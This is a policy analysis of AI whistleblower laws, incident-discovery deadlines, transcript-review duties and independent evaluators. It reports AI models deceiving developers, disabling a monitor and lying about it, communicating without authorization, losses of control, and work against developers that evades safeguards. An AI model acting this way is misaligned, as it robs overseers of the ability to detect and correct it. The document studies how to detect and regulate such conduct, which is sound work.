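SB 53 added a chapter on whistleblowers to California's Labor Code. The chapter reserves its main protections for a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It is unclear how many people that includes. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the Institute for Law and AI, points out that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, because theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading might cover only part of the safety team.

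A covered employee may disclose information if she has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. She may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. LawAI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The chapter doesn't explicitly protect someone who goes to the press, even when the danger is imminent.

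An older California law still protects employees outside this group when they report a violation of any law, including SB 53. An engineer who isn't a covered employee is therefore protected if she reports that her company failed to disclose a critical safety incident, but not if she warns of a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

Under the "reasonable cause" standard, a researcher who reasonably believes that a deception was reportable is protected even if the company relabels the finding and a court later agrees that it was not reportable. But if she accepts that the deception falls short of catastrophic risk and still thinks the authorities should know, SB 53 does not protect her. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths appears not to meet SB 53's threshold, whereas New York's general whistleblower law covers significant danger to a single person.

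Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the reporting employee on its investigation every month and, every quarter, share disclosures and responses with its officers and directors, except any the report accuses. An employee can use this channel to record that a run looked suspicious, which makes it harder for the company to claim later that nobody knew. However, the statute sets no standard for the investigation.

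A company can often guess who wrote an anonymous report when only a few people could have known its contents. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to win a retaliation case under the new chapter. LawAI notes that someone who reports an honest but weak suspicion could therefore lose anonymity and have no claim under the chapter. Internal channels also sometimes fail for practical reasons. For *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes sent test inquiries to the misconduct hotlines of nearly 250 companies and found that about a fifth had obstacles to reporting, such as disconnected phone lines or email that bounced.

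An employee who suffers retaliation has to show that her disclosure contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct is frightening other employees into silence. State fines for retaliation are capped at $10,000 per violation, 1% of the maximum for failing to report an incident, so the employee's lawsuit is the greater risk to a developer.

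Contractors have none of these rights. An earlier version of the bill included them, but the California State Assembly lists their removal among the amendments, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late changes had narrowed who qualifies. This matters because developers often hire outsiders to test their models. If someone at Irregular, which built the tests behind Anthropic's July incidents, had complained that nobody was reading the logs, SB 53 would not have protected that person from Anthropic. The law doesn't mention former employees either, although Governor Newsom's panel has recommended covering both groups.

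### The European directive

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects more people than SB 53 does. It covers employees, contractors, volunteers, job applicants and former staff, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation. LawAI thinks SB 53's omission of relatives deters whistleblowing in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

From August 2, 2026, the AI Act extends the EU Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the act. Employers with at least 50 workers must run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. A whistleblower can also go straight to a public authority, and can go to the press if the authority fails to act in time or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger.

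The EU Whistleblower Directive also suits complaints about deliberate ignorance. It defines breaches to include omissions, as well as acts that defeat the purpose of a rule, and it protects people who report attempts to conceal a breach. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An employee could argue that a developer defeated the purpose of that duty if it stopped reading transcripts to avoid having anything to report.

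In November 2025 the European AI Office opened an encrypted online channel where insiders can report anonymously and receive replies. A researcher in San Francisco can use it, but a European court probably couldn't get her job back if her Californian employer fired her. She would have to rely on California law, and SB 53 doesn't list foreign regulators among those she may tell.

### The proposed federal act

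No federal statute protects AI employees in particular, but Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five cosponsors from both parties introduced a bill in May 2025 that would. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and would let them report to members of Congress. They could report "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, note that federal law has used this standard for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak.

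An employee who won a retaliation case would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for costs including lawyers' fees. Employers could not use contracts to make staff give up these rights or take disputes to private arbitration.

The bill has made little progress. The Senate's health and labor committee is responsible for it, and 22 groups sent the committee's chairman a letter of support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. But a vote to begin debate on the defense bill failed on July 14, and the Senate had not taken it up by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

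In late September Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). A draft that Representatives Trahan and Obernolte circulated before introducing the FRONTIER Act also included whistleblower protections, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. Unless Congress passes Grassley's text by January 3, alone or inside another bill, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

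### Reporting that nobody looked

An employee can disclose that her company isn't looking for deception by its models, even if nobody has found any. The table shows how well each law would protect her.

| What she reports | SB 53 and older California law | Proposed federal act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer found a reportable deception and told no one | Any employee | If the danger is substantial and specific | If the AI Act required a report |
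| A large developer reads fewer transcripts than its published framework promises | Any employee | If the danger is substantial and specific | Possibly |
| The developer promised nothing precise and leaves its transcripts unread | Only a covered employee who reasonably sees a catastrophic danger | If the danger is substantial and specific | Possibly, under the duty to assess risk |

California protects a whistleblower best when the developer has broken a precise promise in its framework, or has made a materially false public claim about keeping it, because both violate SB 53. If the framework is vague, employees can safely report less.

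The federal bill would protect employees who report a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, which seems to describe a company that ignores warning signs. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to delete the phrase. They argue that it would make the employee establish both the danger and the inadequate response, and that an employer could cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defense. They would also extend the bill to violations of state AI laws. Without that change, an employee who reported only that her company had broken its California framework would have no federal protection.

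Deleting the phrase would make her case easier, but she would still have to identify a specific danger, and a million unread transcripts might not contain one. An employee who saw an actual warning sign, as the OpenAI team did in May when models communicated without authorization, could make a much stronger case if nobody followed it up. The bill would therefore give more protection to people who report neglected warnings than to people who report that a company has arranged not to receive any.

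Even a protected report may achieve little. LawAI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. If no rule required the developer to read its transcripts, the Attorney General could have nothing to enforce after receiving the researcher's report.

### What happens when employees speak

Most of the evidence on whistleblowing comes from corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 17% of them, more than any other group. The news media and industry regulators each revealed about 13%, auditors about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission about 7%. The study could include only frauds that someone eventually uncovered.

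In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower lost their job, quit under pressure or ended up with significantly different duties. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave staff of public companies protection from retaliation in 2002, but employees did not reveal a larger share of frauds afterwards.

One reason may be that the protection seldom worked. Richard Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) examined more than 700 decisions from the first three years and found that employees won 3.6% of cases at the initial stage and 6.5% of appeals. According to Gitau and colleagues, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary rather than the public company. Congress closed that gap in 2010. California's undefined term "covered employee" could lead to similar disputes.

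Companies seem to behave better after an employee complains. Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing*, compared companies whose employees had filed whistleblower complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley with similar companies. Accounting irregularities became less common at the companies with complaints, and the difference lasted at least two years. But complaints don't happen at random, and a company might have cleaned up its accounts for the same reasons that led someone to complain.

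The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created cash awards for people who report securities fraud to the SEC. Some companies were already exposed to similar awards under state laws because state pension funds owned their shares. *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) compared them with companies for which the awards were new, and estimated that the federal program cut the probability of accounting fraud at the newly exposed companies by 12% to 22%.

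These results don't fully apply to AI developers. Managers who falsify accounts know what they are doing, so a greater risk of exposure gives them a reason to stop, whereas a developer has to investigate to learn what its model did. Neither study measured whether companies searched less for problems they didn't yet know about.

No published study appears to have measured whether companies changed their research or their records after a leak. The closest evidence is individual allegations, such as the disputed claim that Meta tightened its rules on sensitive research after Frances Haugen's disclosures. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026) adds an allegation that Meta fired two employees who had secretly cooperated with senators, but this concerns retaliation rather than research. Lawyers did cut back on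 written breach reports, but after the Capital One court ruling rather than a leak.

### Payment instead of protection

Under Dodd-Frank, the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. The False Claims Act lets people who expose fraud against the government keep a share of the money recovered. Such awards are common in health care, where the government is a major customer. In the study by Dyck and colleagues, employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, but the gap suggests that awards persuade some people to report fraud when legal protection alone would not.

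Grassley's bill offers whistleblowers no awards. Employees of AI companies can already qualify for an award by reporting that their company misled investors or defrauded the government, but not simply by reporting that a model deceived its developer.

Awards based on California's penalties would be small compared with what AI employees stand to lose. An award of 10% to 30% of the state's maximum fine would be $100,000 to $300,000. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, though OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The federal bill's double back pay might not help much either, because courts disagree over whether back pay includes unvested shares. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to cover equity explicitly and to fine companies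 up to 1% of worldwide revenue for retaliation.

Large awards would also further discourage developers from searching for misbehavior. If payment raised each person's chance of speaking to 10%, a developer in the example would not search even if only one person had to know. The SEC's rules address a related problem by generally denying awards to staff whose main job is compliance or internal audit, with exceptions that include staff who wait 120 days after reporting internally. Companies need to be able to hire people to find problems without awards encouraging those people to go to the regulator first.

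Applied to AI without changes, this exclusion could rule out many of the safety researchers whom SB 53 covers. Lawmakers could instead require a researcher to tell the company first and give it the 15 days that California already allows for a report. They could pay immediately for evidence that a company had deliberately left its records unread, since a developer can't make such tips less likely by searching less. But if awards are a share of penalties, the law would first have to make the failure to search an offense.

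## Duties to search and outside investigators

Lawmakers could indirectly require developers to read their transcripts by treating a developer as having discovered whatever a careful review would have shown. They could also require it directly, by setting a minimum amount of searching and giving outsiders the power to check.

### When has a developer "discovered" something?

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of "discovering" it but doesn't define the word. Suppose a model switches off a monitor and tells staff that the monitor is working, and the run meets all the conditions of the law's deception category. An automated reviewer flags the transcript on March 3, 2027, and sends it to a safety engineer. She reads it on June 1, and her managers agree on June 21 that the run qualifies. A lawyer could date the discovery to the flag, the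 reading or the decision, making the report due on March 18, June 16 or July 6.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 left less room for delay. It gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they learned of it or learned facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that it had occurred. The engineer learned such facts on June 1, so the report would have been due on June 4. Lawmakers then agreed to amendments that brought the act close to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul, announcing the amended version, described the 72 hours as starting when the company determines that an incident has occurred. On that reading, the report would be due on June 24.

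Neither New York wording clearly covers the three months when the flag sat unopened, but American consumer-product law covers this kind of delay. A company must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a dangerous defect. The commission's rules treat a company as knowing what it would have known if it had taken reasonable care. They normally allow five working days for information to pass from an employee who can appreciate its importance to the person responsible for reporting, and ten working days to investigate. After those ten days, the commission assumes that the company has everything a diligent investigation would have found. Under these rules, a report on the March 3 flag would be due by about March 25.

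| Rule | Report due if the engineer opens the flag on June 1 | Report due if nobody ever reads the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | March 18, June 16 or July 6, depending on the meaning of "discovering" | Probably never |
| RAISE Act as first passed | June 4 | Probably never |
| RAISE Act as the governor described it | June 24 | Never |
| Consumer-product rules | About March 25 | Soon after reasonable care would have revealed the incident |

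The consumer-product rules count information that an employee receives, but an AI developer may have software do most of the reading. In Anthropic's widest search, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts. If an AI reviewer writes that another model deceived the company and no employee opens the note, SB 53 doesn't make clear whether the company has discovered anything. Starting the deadline when the AI raises a flag would give developers a reason to make their AI reviewers less sensitive, and many flags are false alarms. A compromise would give staff ten working days to examine each flag and then treat the company as knowing what a proper examination would have shown.

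A developer can be fined for imputed knowledge only if someone exposes the misbehavior. In the well-enforced case of the earlier example, there was a 10% chance that the model had misbehaved. If outsiders would expose it 20% of the time, a developer that didn't search would be fined in 2% of cases. Searching cost the developer $0.2 million on average, so the fine would have to exceed $10 million to change its decision, and California's maximum is $1 million. A court would also have to decide how much reading was reasonable, and a judge who already knows about the misbehavior may think the warning signs were more obvious than they were.

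### What a minimum search would include

An inspector can enforce a direct duty to search even when no one yet knows of any misbehavior. But an order simply to "review transcripts" would achieve little, because the developer would choose a cheap, weak search. The $1 million search in the example left the developer $0.2 million worse off on average, while a $100,000 search that found misbehavior only 5% of the time would leave it just $50,000 worse off. The rule therefore has to specify what the search covers, when it happens and how well it must work.

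The records that most need reading are those outsiders can't see, including records of tests in which a model can run code or reach a network, training runs, and internal work in which a model can change the company's code or safeguards. For reports on internal use, Delaney and colleagues suggest that developers can generally concentrate on the most capable or highest-risk model. Limiting a search duty in the same way would make it less burdensome, but the search would have missed the false tip to Philadelphia police, which came from one of Anthropic's smaller models.

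A rule requiring review within 30 days of each run could have revealed that tip about six weeks sooner and the January intrusion about half a year sooner. Some misbehavior causes harm within minutes, so a model with access to outside systems also needs a monitor that can stop it as it acts.

The search method could combine automated screening of every covered transcript, human review of each flag within a fixed time, and human reading of a random sample of unflagged transcripts. The developer would also have to run tests that give models a chance to deceive it, because they may never do so in ordinary work. All of this depends on a rule requiring developers to keep the transcripts.

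American banks already have a duty to search. They must monitor transactions for signs of money laundering and normally have 30 days to report a suspicious one after detecting it. Federal law protects them from customer lawsuits over these reports and requires independent testing of their monitoring programs.

TD Bank's case shows that a company can limit its search even when it has a duty to search. The bank pleaded guilty to money-laundering and related record-keeping offenses in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. According to the Justice Department, its automated monitoring left out 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024, while executives held down the compliance budget. A bank that monitors 8% of its transaction volume still files suspicious activity reports, so a regulator who only counts reports may not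 notice how much goes unmonitored.

### Telling a weak search from a clean result

If a developer reports only when it finds something, the authority can't tell what its silence means. Lawmakers could instead require reports on a fixed schedule, whether or not the developer found anything. California's duty to summarize "any assessment" comes close to this. Under a fixed schedule, a missing report would be a visible breach, and filing a false report would be a separate offense.

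The report would need to describe the search as well as the result. For internal use, Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers report, among other things:

- the results of "honeypot" tests, which offer the model an apparent chance to misbehave unobserved;
- cases in which the model cheated to earn a reward in training;
- logs of misbehavior that staff have observed;
- how the company monitors the model, and how well its safeguards hold up against a model that is trying to evade them.

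Even a detailed report can hide a weak search. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a developer's model misbehaved during a quarter, and the developer reports finding nothing. If its search would catch misbehavior 80% of the time, the clean report lowers that chance to about 2%. If the search would catch it only 5% of the time, the chance is still about 9.5%, so the authority has learned almost nothing. Over five years of quarterly reports at the same odds, the thorough developer would have an 81% chance of finding misbehavior at least once, and the careless one would have about a 10% chance. A long series of clean reports is therefore suspicious, but five years is too long to wait to detect a weak search.

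A regulator could plant evidence to measure directly how well a developer's search works. It could commission 50 realistic transcripts of deceptive runs, mix them into the developer's archive and count how many the search finds. If the search finds 40, its true success rate on such cases is probably between 67% and 89%. If it finds three, the rate is probably below 20%. Anthropic's check of its offline monitors against the July intrusions was a similar test.

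Planted transcripts test only for the kinds of deception their writers thought of, and a developer's software might learn to recognize the transcripts' style. Rereading a random sample avoids both problems, but a small sample would probably miss events as rare as the July intrusions.

### Evaluators inside the company

Both checks require an outsider to have access to the developer's records. An early version of California's 2025 bill SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but according to the California State Assembly, lawmakers dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns. Illinois included audits in its own frontier AI law, SB 315.

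In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on auditing. SB 813 sets up a system for designating "independent verification organizations", expert bodies that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyzes the first bill as it stood in July. That version called for a minimum standard for checking whether a model complies with state law, and a higher one for models that go well beyond it. An auditor could lose its registration for misrepresenting its findings, for conflicts of interest or for poor documentation. Failing to meet a standard would not by itself make a developer liable, and the committee noted that California had not yet required independent audits. If developers can decline to hire an auditor, a system for approving auditors doesn't ensure that anyone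 examines unread transcripts.

Anthropic has proposed making evaluation compulsory. The committee quotes a framework for regulating advanced AI that the company published in June, under which developers would have six months from enactment to start working with a qualified evaluator that has no financial interest in them. The evaluator would see the developer's latest risk report unredacted, use the developer's most capable models, and ask questions that the developer must reasonably answer. It would then publish a review saying whether it disagrees with the report's main claims. Confidentiality would limit what it could reveal, but it could publish concerns about the developer's behavior during the review.

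This would make it harder for a developer to publish a misleading risk report. It would do less to uncover a deception the developer hadn't found, because the listed access covers reports, models and answers but doesn't mention transcripts. An evaluator could ask what share of its transcripts the developer reads, and say publicly if the answer was unsatisfactory.

In September, Anthropic also committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. OpenAI announced its first agreements, with four organizations, in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether selected models, including unreleased ones, could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning,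 which trains a model by rewarding success. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

These agreements go further than Anthropic's proposal in one respect by letting evaluators see monitoring systems, source code and training data when their work requires it. Apollo's access includes behavior that OpenAI has flagged and records of its interventions. That could reveal a finding that OpenAI had relabeled, but only if someone had flagged the behavior first. METR's assessment of monitoring and Transluce's search for missing tests are better suited to finding what OpenAI hasn't looked for. As ITPro describes them, none of the four projects is a general review of old transcripts.

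If an embedded evaluator finds a deception, the law would still have to specify whether the developer has discovered it. Under the EPA's self-disclosure policy, a company has discovered a violation once any of its agents has reason to believe there was one. An AI law could similarly treat the developer as having discovered the deception on the day the evaluator reports it to the developer.

### The limits of the Hugging Face inquiry

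What an outside investigator can find depends largely on the scope of the inquiry. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy models, examined what OpenAI's agents had done. They published their findings on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own report. METR called its work a brief investigation of the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration. GovAI says the voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because of their limited scope.

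Other disclosures suggest that a wider inquiry might have examined a longer period, since a study of the July attack can't establish how often warning signs like the one in late May had appeared before. It might also have interviewed staff and managers, because the agents' messages alone aren't enough to explain why nobody at OpenAI escalated the May warning. It might have covered other incidents too, since OpenAI later told California's attorney general of more than 80 losses of control.

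The attorney general could issue subpoenas, whereas METR and Redwood could see only what OpenAI agreed to show them. Brundage and colleagues describe this as the usual position, in which the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment that uses non-public information. A request from outside can still prompt a company to look further, as METR's investigation did at Anthropic.

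GovAI proposes requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, followed by checks that the developer made the promised repairs. OpenAI notified European authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but the European rules don't require an outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. If lawmakers adopt the proposal, they could let investigators choose which period and questions to examine, demand records and interview staff. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, has such powers. Federal law also bars the use of the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to fear its conclusions.

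An investigation can begin only after someone reports the incident, so it doesn't by itself make a developer search. It may even discourage searching by adding to the cost of reporting. If the prospect of an investigation raised R from $10 million to $13 million in the well-enforced case, a search would be worth $0.56 million, and the developer's loss from searching would rise from $0.2 million to $0.44 million. The expected penalty for not searching would then have to more than double to keep the developer searching.

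### California's November recommendations

California's Government Operations Agency consulted Cal OES and four outside experts and proposed a broader system in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published in mid-November. The state would set baseline standards for AI companies, and independent bodies would test and verify compliance at every stage of training, development and deployment, as summarized in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

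Licensed verification organizations would turn those standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Regulators would then learn of problems even if the developer hadn't reported them. The organizations would have "sufficient access to the models". Lawmakers would need to specify that this includes transcripts, because an evaluator who can only run a model can't see what it did earlier.

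The agency also recommends that the state be able to revoke an auditor's license and that it consider assigning auditors to companies itself. After any emergency shutdown, Cal OES would have to investigate and update its safety guidance.

The proposed 48-hour deadline for critical incidents would work badly without a definition of discovery, because a company that could choose its own date of discovery would gain more time than the 13 days the shorter deadline saves. In the March example, the managers made their decision 20 days after the engineer's reading and 110 days after the flag.

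The recommendations need legislation. On November 23, Newsom said his administration had drafted it and he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). The Legislature returns on December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting" and shutdown powers, according to Jefferson Public Radio. His promise doesn't mention outside verification.

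### Cost, dependence and checklists

Developers will object to the cost, though software can do most of the reading. Suppose a transcript averages 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and an AI reviewer costs $3 per million tokens, or six cents per transcript. The 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed for Anthropic would then cost about $550,000 to review, and all 481 million in the archive about $29 million. If the reviewer flagged one transcript in 10,000 and a person spent ten minutes on each flag, checking the flags from the full archive would take about 8,000 hours, or four people working for a year. These prices are illustrative, and long agent runs could cost many times more, but the sum is still small for a company with billions in revenue. A smaller developer might struggle to pay it, so lawmakers could limit the duty to large frontier developers, as SB 53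 does with safety frameworks.

Outside evaluators usually depend on the companies they judge. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories to keep getting work, according to Jefferson Public Radio. METR has investigated the Hugging Face attack, agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents and signed up for two more assessments at OpenAI. Few organizations have METR's expertise, so developers have few alternatives. METR also has few clients.

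The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran a two-year experiment there. For some plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. Auditors under the old system tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

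The Gujarat result supports California's idea of having officials assign evaluations. But an evaluation of a model is harder to check than a smokestack reading, which an inspector can repeat with the same instrument. Two experts may read the same transcript and disagree about whether the model was lying. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, that staff wait before moving between auditors and developers, and that a separate body oversee the auditors.

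Regular searches can also become a formality. A developer could fully comply with a rule to scan for web addresses and still miss model deception that stayed inside the company. Brundage and colleagues warn against a "checkbox exercise" and would let auditors define their own tests instead of confirming those the company picked. They grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust, and consider it not yet feasible for an audit to rule out serious deception by the company. Planted transcripts help keep searches from becoming a formality because the regulator can change them every quarter, so the developer has to look for deception in general.

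No search duty covers records the developer doesn't hold, such as those of a model whose weights it has released. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite a University of Toronto demonstration in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. They add that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026. They argue for incident reporting that is independent of the developer.
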